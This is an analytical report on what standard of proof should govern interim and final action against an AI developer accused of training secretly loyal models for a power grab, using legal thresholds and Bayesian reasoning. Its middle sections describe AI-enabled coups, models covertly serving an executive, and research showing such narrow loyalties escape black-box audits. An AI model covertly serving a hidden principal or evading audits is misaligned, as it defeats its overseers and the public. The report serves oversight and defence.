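# How much proof should be required before acting on an unconfirmed allegation that an AI developer is misusing its models

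## What is being alleged, and what does it mean to act before it is confirmed?

A misuse allegation against an AI developer is a claim that the people in charge of the company are using its models, or have altered them, for illegitimate ends. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are concerned here. They build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Some misuse would be fairly ordinary crime, such as reading a competitor's email. This report is about a more serious kind, the power grab, in which one person or a small group tries to gain control they have no lawful claim to.

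An allegation that an AI developer is misusing its models will most likely come from someone inside the company or close to it, and for a while nobody outside can check it. Whoever has authority over the company must decide how much proof to require. Acting on a false claim could wreck a business and several reputations, but waiting for certainty could leave it too late to prevent harm. As of early December 2026, no confirmed case of AI company leaders attempting a power grab with their models had become public, so there was no track record to guide that decision.

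### Why only a few insiders might know

The main account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought released in April 2025. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI systems that outperform top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking would weaken this check, and it describes three risk factors.

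One is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, meaning it openly obeys a particular leader. In Forethought's example, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management persuades the company that these would reduce productivity too much. Hardly anyone except the people who heard that argument would know what the system will and won't refuse, and the system may replace the engineers who objected.

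An allegation might also concern exclusive access. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the strongest model, citing productivity or legal liability, and outsiders might not know that the model exists. When Forethought wrote, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Outsiders still depend heavily on what companies and their staff tell them. In August 2026, the public learned that Anthropic had a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5 because the company disclosed it in a risk report, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In November, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reported employees' fears about unreleased models at both companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Those fears were about the models' safety,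 not about leaders plotting anything, so the case is comparable only in how the information got out.

The remaining risk factor is secret loyalty, where a model has been trained to covertly serve one person or group. Forethought imagines a chief executive who, "without any humans knowing", directs AI workers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which then pass it on to their successors. Some of those successors could end up in government or the military.

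All of this assumed AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. Forethought believed that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model at that time would take so much technical work that somebody would notice. As AI systems take over AI research, fewer people are involved, which weakens that protection and leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. In *AI Integrity* (2026), Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models could not yet scheme in a sophisticated way on someone's behalf but might soon be able to.

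The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a fictional scenario of a takeover by a chief executive. Its team's guesses at the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming that AI systems do not themselves take over. These guesses are not based on observed frequencies, and they cannot be used as the probability that a particular accusation is true.

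### What counts as a secret loyalty

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This actor, whom they call the principal, could be an AI company executive, among others. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally. An investigator would therefore have to establish that the model favours someone, that a person meant it to, and that the company concealed it. A company that openly instructs its model to put the company first has not created a secret loyalty, though it may deserve criticism.

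Loyalties also differ in breadth. A model with a narrow loyalty might do one fixed thing when given a password, such as inserting a particular flaw into software. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to act on it in every conversation and choose how to do so. Broad loyalties are more dangerous, but researchers have so far built only narrow ones.

The closest public case involved Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but said it was unintended and resulted from information the model had about its own origins. The model had favoured a named person without anyone disclosing it, but intent was not established and there was no power grab.

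### An invented case

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer reports that the chief executive has ordered a hidden training run to make the company's next model secretly loyal to him. The engineer has two screenshots. One shows a message, apparently from the chief executive, asking for the run. The other shows a large job on the company's computers that only a few accounts can open. The engineer has no access to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model behaves.

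The allegation combines several claims. The message may be genuine, the run may have happened, and the model may have come out loyal, but each could be true without the next. There could also be an innocent explanation. Safety researchers deliberately build models with hidden loyalties to test whether anyone can detect them, and they have good reason to restrict access to the results. A screenshot of such a project might look much like the engineer's.

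### Why the answer may take weeks

Secrecy makes such an allegation hard to confirm. Developers guard their training methods from competitors and spies, so restricted jobs are unsurprising, and most employees could not say what a restricted job contains.

Examining the model for a hidden loyalty is hard. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small open models a narrow loyalty to a particular politician and then tried to expose it with black-box tests, in which the tester can only query the model. Five standard techniques found nothing when the testers did not know which politician the loyalty favoured, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. When the testers knew the politician's name, the best result for any technique on any model was 17%. The engineer's report supplies a name, which improves an auditor's chances, but they remain poor.

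Checking the training data worked better. When about an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven transcripts that an AI monitor rated most worrying came from the planted set. When the share fell to about 3%, one of the three rated most worrying did. These samples are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more careful attacker might disguise the data. Still, a single flagged transcript could be enough to start an investigation if the investigator can access the data.

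Other experiments give mixed results on how much access an auditor needs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* describes a test in which auditors with the model's weights and training data uncovered a planted goal, while a team limited to queries failed. But in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that their automated investigator did best with black-box tools. Success varied greatly with how they had put the behaviour into the model, which an outsider investigating a real allegation would not know. A clean result from queries alone should therefore offer little reassurance.

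*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, in controlled settings, a small amount of further training can reveal hidden behaviours even when the auditor doesn't know the trigger. This newer method is promising, but an auditor would need to be able to train the suspect model, and the company decides who can do that.

Outsiders could begin checking an allegation without the company's help. The May 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests that a government which suspects one developer could have rival companies' models check the suspect model's work, since the same person is unlikely to have corrupted them all. This seems useful if the model is already misbehaving, but a dormant secret loyalty would leave no discrepancy for them to find. The method also becomes less effective if one company gets far ahead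 of the rest.

The best evidence may be in the company's internal messages rather than in the model. The same essay points out that a person who wants AI researchers to install a loyalty has to tell them so in fairly plain language. If the engineer is right, the chief executive's instructions are probably in a chat log, but the log belongs to his company. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. Even a friendly outside review tends to rely on what the company provides. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for example, was based on an unredacted report and other materials that Anthropic had shared. That arrangement can work well when the company wants the review, but it is poorly suited to a case in which the accused controls the files.

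### Who could act

An intervener is whoever decides whether to act on the allegation. There are several candidates, with quite different powers:

- The company's board can hire outside lawyers, cut off an executive's access to systems, and suspend or dismiss him. It can move within hours. It also gets most of its information from management, and a founder may control enough votes to replace it.
- A regulator can demand documents, inspect, or order changes, but only as far as its statute allows.
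- A prosecutor can open an investigation, seek subpoenas and search warrants, and eventually bring charges. The choice of charge may be awkward. According to Banerjee and Aarne, US espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved, whereas nobody has tested the main computer-crime statute against insiders who subvert a model through access they legitimately have.
- A court can order people to keep records or to stop doing something, normally after somebody else has brought the matter before it.
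- A minister, or a cabinet secretary in the United States, may have procurement, export or emergency powers that work faster than any of the above.

Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so a ministerial power to take over a developer on thin evidence could itself be used to stage one.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is acting against a developer when the allegation is untrue. In the invented case, the board might suspend a chief executive who had approved a legitimate safety experiment, and the company might lose months of work and its best customers. A miss is failing to act when the allegation is true. The company would then deploy the loyal model and perhaps use it to train its successor.

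An intervener who waits, such as a board that postpones its decision until the training run has ended, accepts some risk of failing to act on a true allegation. The sensible level of proof, or threshold, is how probable the allegation must be to justify a given step. It depends on how bad it would be to take that step on a false allegation or fail to take it on a true one.

### What the law means by proof

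Legal systems already grade proof. The usual ladder, from weakest to strongest, looks like this in US law:

| Standard | What it asks for | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts pointing to wrongdoing, beyond a hunch | A brief police stop |
| Probable cause | A reasonable ground for belief, tied to this person or place | An arrest or search warrant |
| Balance of probabilities ("preponderance of the evidence" in the US) | More likely true than not | Most civil lawsuits |
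| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Some civil cases and a few matters in criminal procedure |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A judge or jury firmly convinced | A criminal conviction |

Courts mostly decline to attach percentages to the standards in these rows. In Maryland v. Pringle (2003), the US Supreme Court described probable cause as "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court had earlier made the same point about reasonable suspicion. The balance of probabilities is the exception, since "more likely than not" means more than 50%. For clear and convincing evidence, the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* says only that just over 50% would fall short.

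Judges who do give numbers disagree with each other, and their numbers sometimes conflict with the law. In 1982, the legal scholar McCauliff published a survey that asked all federal judges to quantify nine standards, and concluded that the standards were ambiguous enough to confuse the people meant to apply them. *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, a later survey of 124 judges, found that answers for reasonable suspicion and probable cause varied widely. The judges also gave probable cause nearly the same number as the balance of probabilities, although four Supreme Court justices had written in 1983 that probable cause does not require a belief to be more likely true than false. An intervener who hears that there is "probable cause" to believe the engineer therefore can't infer a specific probability from the phrase.

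These standards bind police, prosecutors and courts. A board deciding whether to suspend its chief executive usually has no such graduated standards to follow, only its duties to the company and the terms of the executive's contract.

### Interim steps and final findings

A final finding settles what happened and attaches consequences to it, such as a conviction, a fine or a dismissal for misconduct. An interim step comes before the facts are settled and is meant to be reversible. One example is a preservation order, which requires the company to keep records it might otherwise delete. Another is an independent review, in which people controlled by neither the accuser nor the accused examine the allegation. A third is a temporary restriction, which bars some use, release, training run or person's access for a limited time.

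An intervener can order an interim step without believing that the chief executive did it. The suspicion only has to be serious enough to justify that particular burden for as long as it lasts. Keeping its computer logs is a very small burden for an innocent company, so two screenshots might be enough to require this but nowhere near enough to stop the release of the next model.

Reversibility is a matter of degree, however. A company can restart a paused training run but cannot recover the lost time, and more people will hear that a chief executive was suspended than that he returned. Provisional legal decisions do not always have a low standard of proof, either. US federal courts can require clear and convincing evidence that a defendant has broken a condition of pretrial release, even though the trial has not begun.

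## How do the costs of a false alarm and a miss set the proof required?

A short calculation shows how much more proof a severe step needs than a mild one. Some US judges use the same calculation when deciding whether to issue an order before trial.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that the allegation is true, given what the intervener knows (how much one insider's word should raise p is a separate problem). Let c be the harm a step does if the allegation is false, and b the loss it prevents if the allegation is true, minus any harm it does to customers and other bystanders.

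An intervener who holds back loses b if the allegation is true, so the expected loss from holding back is p·b. An intervener who acts has done harm c for nothing if the allegation is false, so the expected loss from acting is (1 − p)·c. Acting is better when

p·b > (1 − p)·c

The right-hand side equals c − p·c. Adding p·c to both sides gives p·(b + c) > c, and dividing by b + c gives

p > c / (c + b)

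The threshold is therefore c/(c + b). If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, it is 50%, which is the civil standard of more likely than not. Requiring 95% makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, and acting at 1% makes sense only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

Doubling both c and b leaves the threshold unchanged. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, uses this point against the common argument that criminal trials need strict proof because the stakes are high. High stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too, so an argument for strict proof has to consider b as well as c. A developer's lawyers will no doubt say that nobody should act against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars without overwhelming evidence, but that argument considers only c.

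It is also easy to overstate b, which counts only the damage that this particular step would prevent, not all the damage a power grab would do. If the chief executive has already copied the model elsewhere, a shutdown order may prevent almost none of that damage.

### The same rule in court

US judges face this problem whenever somebody asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party until the trial is over. In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf proposed, in *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions*, that the judge estimate the irreparable loss each side would probably suffer from a mistaken ruling and choose the course with the smaller loss. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this into algebra. A judge should grant the injunction only if

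P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. With P as p, Hp as b and Hd as c, this is the inequality derived above. Posner, who was then a federal appeals judge, cited Leubsdorf and wrote that only the formula was new. He also allowed for harm to third parties, which goes on whichever side it belongs. Most victims of a power grab would be third parties in this sense.

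*Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (Mullenix, 1987) reproduces Leubsdorf's own example, which involves much smaller sums. A poor man claims an extra $20 a month in welfare. The money would let him buy food in bulk, so it is worth $32 a month to him. Judgment is five months away, so wrongly refusing an injunction would cost him $160 and wrongly granting one would cost the agency $100. Neither could recover the loss afterwards. The threshold is 100/260, or about 38%. The judge puts his chance of winning at 40%, so he gets the injunction even though he will probably lose the case.

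Mullenix objected that the extra $12 a month is only the man's own valuation of the groceries. Without it, each side has $100 at stake, the threshold rises to 50%, and the judge should refuse. She expected the lawyer with the best numbers to usually win under such a rule. This is a fair worry about AI developers, which can afford to hire many economists to produce those numbers.

The facts of Posner's case are not very reassuring either. A small manufacturer of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, the largest in the medical supply business, and a district judge ordered it to honour the contract until trial. Two months later the manufacturer filed for bankruptcy. Posner's court upheld the order and doubted that it had caused the bankruptcy, though the manufacturer could still ask the district judge to lift the order. Judge Swygert dissented. He complained that the majority had never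 put a number on any variable in its formula, and he didn't think anyone could.

Bonds are also more useful in a contract dispute over staplers than in a case about a secret loyalty. In the stapler case, the distributor had posted a $5 million bond, from which the manufacturer could claim if the injunction turned out to be wrongful. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) explains that courts should leave out harm that a bond would make good, because only irreparable harm counts. A defendant can also sometimes avoid an injunction by posting a bond. In a secret loyalty case, however, an engineer with two screenshots can't cover a frontier developer's losses, and no company could post a bond large enough to cover the harm from a successful power grab.

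The formula can still be useful even though, as Swygert noted, its variables are hard to measure. Bray quotes the legal scholar Douglas Laycock, who thought it helpful because it shows how the factors relate, but misleading because each factor covers a range of possible developments. Laycock suggested that judges think in terms like strong case and weak case, or severe harm and some harm. Courts in the 2026 Anthropic cases balanced harms without exact figures, though none of those cases concerned a power grab by the company's leaders.

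### Numbers for the invented case

In the invented case of the engineer with two screenshots, one unit of harm is what an independent review would do to the company if the chief executive is innocent: some legal fees, staff time and an unpleasant few weeks. The numbers below are made up. Each row counts only what a step adds to the step above it.

| Step | Extra harm if false (c) | Extra loss averted if true (b) | Threshold | Threshold if c/b is wrong by a factor of five |
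|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation order | 0.1 | 10 | about 1% | 0.2% to 5% |
| Independent review | 1 | 20 | about 5% | 1% to 20% |
| Targeted restriction on the suspect model | 20 | 60 | 25% | 6% to 63% |
| Full shutdown of the company's models | 100 | 100 | 50% | 17% to 83% |

Each further step should be judged only by the harm and benefit it adds. Suppose the intervener thinks there is a 40% chance that the allegation is true. Compared with doing nothing, taking all four steps looks barely worthwhile, with an expected benefit of 76 units (40% of 190) and an expected harm of about 73 (60% of 121.1). But stopping at the targeted restriction gives an expected benefit of 36 and an expected harm of about 13. Going on to the full shutdown adds 40 units of expected benefit and 60 of expected harm, so someone who only compares the most drastic option with doing nothing will overreact.

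Some of these thresholds stay low even if the estimates behind them are far off. If the preservation order were ten times as burdensome as the table assumes, its threshold would still be only 9%. The review's threshold would be no more than 20% even if the true ratio of harm to benefit were five times the table's. An intervener can therefore order either step without much argument about the exact probability. This fits Bray's view that injunctions meant to keep the court's options open depend less than others on who is likely to win.

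The thresholds for the restriction and the shutdown are less reliable. A range of 6% to 63% is too wide to help much, so an intervener would need to know what the model does, who relies on it and how soon the company plans to release it. The order of the rows could also change. If the suspect model has no customers yet, keeping it in the laboratory might cost 3 units rather than 20. The threshold for doing so would then fall to about 5%, the same as for the review, and the intervener might do both at once.

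The relevant probability can also depend on the action being considered. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the chief executive's message is genuine, an 80% chance that the training run then went ahead, and a 50% chance that the run, if it happened, produced a loyal model. The chance that all three are true is 28%, which is the figure to use when deciding whether to restrict the model. The case for cutting off the chief executive's access before he tries again depends only on the message and the run being real, so the figure for that decision is 56%. Similarly, Bray points out that a judge considering an interim order may have to predict both whether the plaintiff will win and whether the court would then choose the remedy that the order protects.

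A false alarm may also benefit someone else, and that gain could be added to c. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argues that a wrongful injunction involves two errors, the harm to the party it binds and the undeserved gain to the other side, and that both distort how people behave. If a targeted restriction on an innocent developer gave a rival 10 units' worth of customers who never came back, c would be 30 and the threshold would rise from 25% to 33%. This matters most where the rival may have contributed to the allegation, since the gain gives it a reason to make another. Lichtman would likewise add the wrongdoer's gain from a miss to b. In a power grab, that gain is hard to separate from what everyone else loses, so the invented figures already include it in b.

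### How the threshold changes behaviour

Executives and researchers will know roughly how much proof an intervener requires, and some of them will behave differently because of it. The calculation so far has left out how this affects which allegations arise.

This question is the main subject of Kaplow's article. He imagines a tribunal that sees two groups of people, one that has done something harmful and one that has done something harmless that looks similar. Harmful acts tend to produce stronger evidence, but the evidence overlaps, so any cutoff will let off some of the guilty and punish some of the innocent. Lowering the cutoff punishes more people in both groups. Because people foresee the risk of punishment, some give up harmful acts they were considering, which is deterrence, and others give up useful ones, which Kaplow calls chilling.

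The best standard of proof depends on how many harmful and useful acts a small change in the standard would discourage, and on how much harm or good those acts would have done. It depends little on whether the particular defendant is more than 50% likely to be guilty. If the harmful act is disastrous and easy to deter, and few useful acts resemble it, weak evidence should be enough. If many useful acts resemble it and wrongdoers would go ahead anyway, the tribunal should require very strong evidence.

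Kaplow also shows that requiring stronger proof can increase the number of innocent people who suffer. When investigators respond to harm that has already happened, a higher standard of proof may weaken deterrence, which leads to more harm, more investigations and more chances to accuse the wrong person.

All of this concerns punishment for past acts. When an authority decides what to allow in future, as with a drug licence, a merger or an injunction, Kaplow finds that something close to the simple c and b calculation is correct. He compares it to medicine, where a 50% rule would not suit every treatment. A doctor may suggest a harmless vitamin to a patient who probably doesn't need it, but wants to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting a dangerous cancer treatment.

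Restricting a suspect model is mostly meant to prevent future harm, so the thresholds in the table are a reasonable start. But a restriction would also affect what other people do. If a secretive training job and an ambiguous message are enough to get a model restricted, some laboratories will stop building the hidden-loyalty models that safety researchers use for tests. At the same time, a chief executive who expects a quick response to an engineer's report has more reason not to tamper with the training pipeline. He might also give his instructions in person instead of in writing.

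In cases with both kinds of effect, Kaplow adds up the benefits on one side and the costs on the other. In a crude version for the targeted restriction, if each wrongful restriction also frightens other laboratories out of research worth 20 units, c doubles to 40 and the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. If each justified restriction also deters another plot that would have done 60 units of harm, b doubles to 120. With both changes, the threshold is back at 25%. Which effect is larger isn't obvious and probably varies by step. A review that ends in a private letter clearing the researchers should discourage fewer of them than a public order against their model.

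### If a miss would be catastrophic

The most worrying feature of the formula is that an enormous b pushes the threshold close to zero. Suppose a successful power grab would be permanent, and a full shutdown would avert a loss of 1,000,000 units rather than 100. The threshold for the shutdown would fall from 50% to 0.01%, which almost any rumour would meet.

Governments have reasoned somewhat like this before. The journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) takes its title from a view he attributed to the US vice-president Dick Cheney, that a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. The formula is slightly less extreme, because at a probability of 1% it still counts 99% of the harm of a false alarm, whereas treating 1% as a certainty ignores that harm. But if b is large enough, both lead to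 the same decision.

Part of the answer is that milder steps may already avert most of the catastrophe. If the total loss is 10,000 units, and preserving the logs, reviewing the allegation and keeping the suspect model in the laboratory would together avert 9,900 of them, then the full shutdown can avert at most 100 more, and its threshold is still 50%. But the objection now applies to the targeted restriction, which averts nearly 9,900 units while causing a loss of 20, and so has a threshold of about 0.2%. A threshold that low may not be absurd for a narrow restriction on an unreleased model.

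Acting on a false allegation could also lead to the catastrophe, because a minister could use a shutdown power in a coup of his own, for instance by closing the developer that refused to help him. With b at 10,000 and c at 100, the threshold is about 1%. If there is a 1% chance that a baseless shutdown helps the intervener to seize power, with the same loss of 10,000, c rises to 200 and the threshold to about 2%. If the chance is 10%, the threshold is about 10%, and for an intervener who can't be trusted at all, with a chance of say 50%, it is about 34%. The threshold therefore depends on who holds the power, and it should be lower for a board that can only restrict its own company's model than for a president who can shut down any company's model.

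False alarms also accumulate. If an intervener acts on every allegation that has a 1% chance of being true, there will be about 99 false alarms for each real plot. The formula accounts for this by multiplying c by the chance of being wrong each time, but it assumes that the ninety-ninth false alarm does no more damage than the first. If there were five frontier developers, 99 wrongful shutdowns would mean about twenty each, and probably none of them could stay in business. Rivals and foreign states would also notice that a rumour was enough to trigger a shutdown and would spread more rumours, making the next one less likely to be true.

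Each discredited alarm may make people slower to believe the next. Suppose a wrongful shutdown makes interveners 10 percentage points less likely to respond to a later true allegation, and there is a 5% chance of such an allegation. With 10,000 units at stake, this adds 50 units to c, half as much again as the direct cost of the shutdown. These inputs are guesses, but a larger catastrophe raises the cost of a false alarm as well as the cost of a miss, so c grows along with b.

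These replies show that the threshold for drastic action falls much less than the simple calculation implies, though not that a tiny probability of disaster can safely be ignored. Nobody can tell a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.1% using two screenshots, so when b is huge, the decision depends on a number that the intervener has more or less invented. Bray suggests using the merits as a filter for injunctions, so that the court refuses one, however great the claimed harm, unless the applicant can show a serious question. He also warns judges against trying to prevent every possible harm before trial, because the costs and the risk of error are too high, and says they should look for an order that is good enough. An intervener could reasonably adopt Bray's filter and ask for some specific, checkable fact before taking any action against a developer.

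### What waiting is worth

The intervener can usually wait and decide again when it knows more, an option the calculation has also left out. Brooks (2023) argues that this option is the real difference between a preliminary hearing and a trial, and that courts should weigh how well each interim choice preserves later options.

Suppose an independent review would settle the matter in a week. Let d be the part of b that would be lost during that week if the allegation is true. Restricting the model today risks doing harm c for nothing, while waiting for the review risks only d. Restricting it today is better when p·d > (1 − p)·c, so the threshold for acting today is

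c / (c + d)

This formula replaces the whole loss in the original with d, the loss from delay. For the targeted restriction, c is 20. If a week's delay would lose 5 units, the threshold for acting before the review is 80%, compared with 25% when the choice was to act now or never. If the company will release the model on Thursday and nobody could recall it afterwards, d is close to the full 60 and the threshold is 25% again.

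Likewise, a catastrophic loss of 10,000 units doesn't justify immediate action if the review will finish well before any of the loss becomes unavoidable. It may justify acting immediately if the suspect model is about to train its successor, or if the chief executive could copy the weights somewhere no court can reach. The low threshold then applies, and interveners will sometimes have to restrict a model on evidence they would normally consider thin.

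Real reviews are less conclusive than this one. Auditors with limited access often fail to find a hidden loyalty, and the less a review is likely to reveal, the less it is worth waiting for. The company might also destroy evidence during the wait, which increases d. A preservation order makes the wait less dangerous for very little money, which is another reason to begin with one.

A middle course is to restrict the model only until the review is finished. If that did 2 units of harm rather than 20, and the week's delay would do 5, the threshold would be about 29%. Bray thinks courts should put expiry dates on orders more often, and should ask the parties to suggest milestones at which new information might justify ending or extending an order. He also wants scheduled second looks because a judge who has publicly predicted the result tends to stick to the prediction. A board that has announced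 the suspension of its chief executive would probably find it at least as hard to change its mind.

### The case for a single high standard

Some people would rather skip this arithmetic and require one demanding standard, such as clear and convincing evidence, for any step against a developer. One good reason is that a company can plan around a fixed rule but not around an intervener's private estimate of b. In his dissent in the stapler case, Swygert similarly preferred the traditional four-part test and predicted that lawyers would dress up their arguments in numbers.

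A fixed standard also makes similar companies more likely to get similar treatment. Without one, two officials with the same evidence could reach opposite results because one finds AI more frightening. *The Law of Vibes* (Cogdill, 2024) argues that the standard for preliminary injunctions should minimise the effect of judges' biases. The argument seems stronger for ministers and regulators, who often have political reasons to like or dislike a particular company.

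Protection against political use is probably the best reason for a tough standard of proof. Kaplow says that a very tough standard may be right where a government might prosecute its opponents, because the government can concentrate its resources on a single target and may even fabricate evidence. He notes that the danger isn't limited to criminal cases, since fines and damage to reputation can serve an overzealous official well when the target is a corporation. But he adds that abusive cases are hard to identify in advance, so the tough standard has to cover many honest ones too. It also hinders the prosecution of corruption, because prosecuting corrupt officials can look much like prosecuting political opponents from outside. It would hinder action against a power grab by a developer with friends in government in the same way.

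In *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, Bray finds that US federal judges increasingly decide motions for preliminary injunctions on the merits alone. He criticises this because the injunction is supposed to protect the court's ability to give a remedy later. Leubsdorf (2007), in *Preliminary Injunctions*, argues that courts should keep considering both the merits and the irreparable harm. He was replying to a proposal to grant an injunction to every plaintiff who had some claim and posted a bond for the defendant's losses.

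A single high standard of proof for allegations against AI developers would be too strict for the actions at the bottom of the table. Requiring a 75% probability of guilt for a preservation order would imply that making an innocent company keep its logs is three times as bad as letting a guilty one delete them. That threshold would also be nearly impossible to meet, because the evidence needed to reach it is in those logs.

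The argument is much more persuasive at the top of the table. If the power to shut down a developer is dangerous enough in political hands to triple the harm of using it wrongly, c rises to 300 while b is 100, and the threshold is 75%. A legislature, or a board acting for its own company, could keep most of the benefits of a fixed rule by setting a separate standard for each kind of step before anyone makes an allegation. A serious and specific claim could be enough to freeze the records, while a full shutdown would normally require clear and convincing evidence. The intervener would decide which standard the evidence met, but could not adjust the standard to suit the company.

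## How far should one insider's word move the intervener?

A threshold is useful only if the intervener can roughly estimate how likely the allegation is to be true. In the hypothetical case, the engineer's report might raise that probability from 1% to about 9%, which is enough to justify a preservation order and an independent review, but not nearly enough to restrict the model.

### The calculation

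The starting point is the base rate, which is how often allegations of this kind turn out to be true. Suppose it is 1%. Of 10,000 claims that an AI company's leaders are secretly training a model to serve them, including anonymous emails and social media rumours, 100 would be true and 9,900 false.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false. Suppose half of true allegations come from a named employee with some first-hand knowledge and a couple of screenshots, but only 5% of false ones do. The ratio is 50/5, or 10. If there are 100 true allegations and 9,900 false ones, 50 of the true ones and 495 of the false ones will look like the engineer's, so the chance that the engineer is right is 50/545, or about 9%. It is this low because false allegations outnumber true ones by 99 to 1.

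The same calculation is quicker with odds. Odds of 1 to 99, multiplied by 10, become 10 to 99. Further evidence multiplies them again. Suppose a data specialist on another team, who has never spoken to the engineer, reports that a manager told her to keep a batch of training data out of the usual records. If such a report is 8 times as likely when the allegation is true as when it is false, the odds become 80 to 99, a probability of about 45%.

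In the invented case, the engineer's report alone clears the thresholds for a preservation order (about 1%) and a review (about 5%). Both reports together bring the probability to 45%, which also clears the threshold for a targeted restriction (25%) and is close to the one for a full shutdown (50%). But if a review could settle the matter within a week at little risk, the threshold for restricting the model first was 80%, and 45% is well below that. It would still be enough for a restriction that lasts only as long as the review (about 29%).

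### When two witnesses count as one

The probability rises to 45% only if the data specialist knows something the engineer doesn't. If she had heard about the plot from the engineer, she might well repeat the story whether or not it was true. The ratio for her report would then be about 1, and the probability would stay at 9%. The same goes for two people who saw the same screenshot.

Often the intervener won't know whether two witnesses share a source, and even a small doubt about this can noticeably weaken the second account. Suppose an independent specialist would come forward 80% of the time if the allegation were true and 10% of the time if it were false, while one who had merely heard the story would repeat it 90% of the time in either case. If there is a 50% chance that she merely heard it, those figures become 85% and 50%. The ratio between them drops from 8 to 1.7, and the probability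 that the allegation is true drops from 45% to 15%. Even a 10% chance of a shared source would reduce it to 31%. Asking each witness how they found out is therefore one of the most useful things an investigator can do, and it takes little effort.

A long list of witnesses can have the same weakness. An intervener with as many witnesses as Mills had for her report on safety fears would want to know how many had seen test results themselves, because a dozen employees who have read the same alarming memo add little evidence beyond the memo itself.

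### How often ordinary allegations hold up

Nobody has measured the base rate for power grabs, but ordinary workplace complaints are much better documented. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators at least partly substantiated 44% of allegations, and the middle half of organisations ranged from 28% to 62%.

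Rates also vary by subject. Across all organisations, investigators substantiated 83% of reports of an imminent threat, 74% of those about data privacy, 40% of those about bribery and corruption, and 16% of those about retaliation. Some rates change a lot from year to year. The rate for improper political activity, which seems a little closer to a power grab than most categories, rose from 16% in 2023 to 45% in 2024.

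The share of US government whistleblower disclosures that are substantiated depends heavily on the denominator. The US Office of Special Counsel receives disclosures of wrongdoing from federal employees and refers some of them to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate. According to its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, the office received 2,535 new disclosures that year and referred 23. It also forwarded 49 finished agency reports, some from earlier years' referrals. Agencies had substantiated the disclosure in 30 of those cases and had not in 17. The 30 cases are 64% of the investigations with a clear result, but equal to about 1% of the disclosures received that year.

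Hardly any of the other 99% of disclosures led to an agency investigation, so the 1% figure does not mean that they were false. In fiscal year 2022 the office referred 27 of 928 disclosures. In fiscal year 2025 it had nearly three times as many and referred 23, according to its own table. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* treats this as a failure of oversight, though it gives the 2025 figure as 27. The extra disclosures may have been weak, or the office may have become stricter or busier, but the figures can't show which.

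Depending on which of these rates an intervener borrowed, they could arrive at almost any probability that the allegation is true. The table applies the two likelihood ratios from the invented case, 10 and 8, to different base rates.

| Base rate | After the engineer's report | After a second, independent report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 7% |
| 1% | 9% | 45% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 44% (NAVEX median) | 89% | 98% |

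The NAVEX median is too high a base rate for allegations like this, because it would make one engineer with two screenshots enough to shut down a frontier developer. Most workplace reports concern frequent behavior that colleagues can see, with incivility the most common type. The employer also usually wants to know whether the report is true, or at least doesn't let the accused control the records.

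The true base rate for power grabs is probably much lower, because attempts must be far rarer than rudeness by managers. People who work at AI companies hear a lot about AI-enabled coups and may be quick to suspect one, but they also have well-paid jobs to lose, which should discourage flimsy accusations. The preservation order is the only step justified in every row of the table, though only barely in the top row.

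### What an unsubstantiated report means

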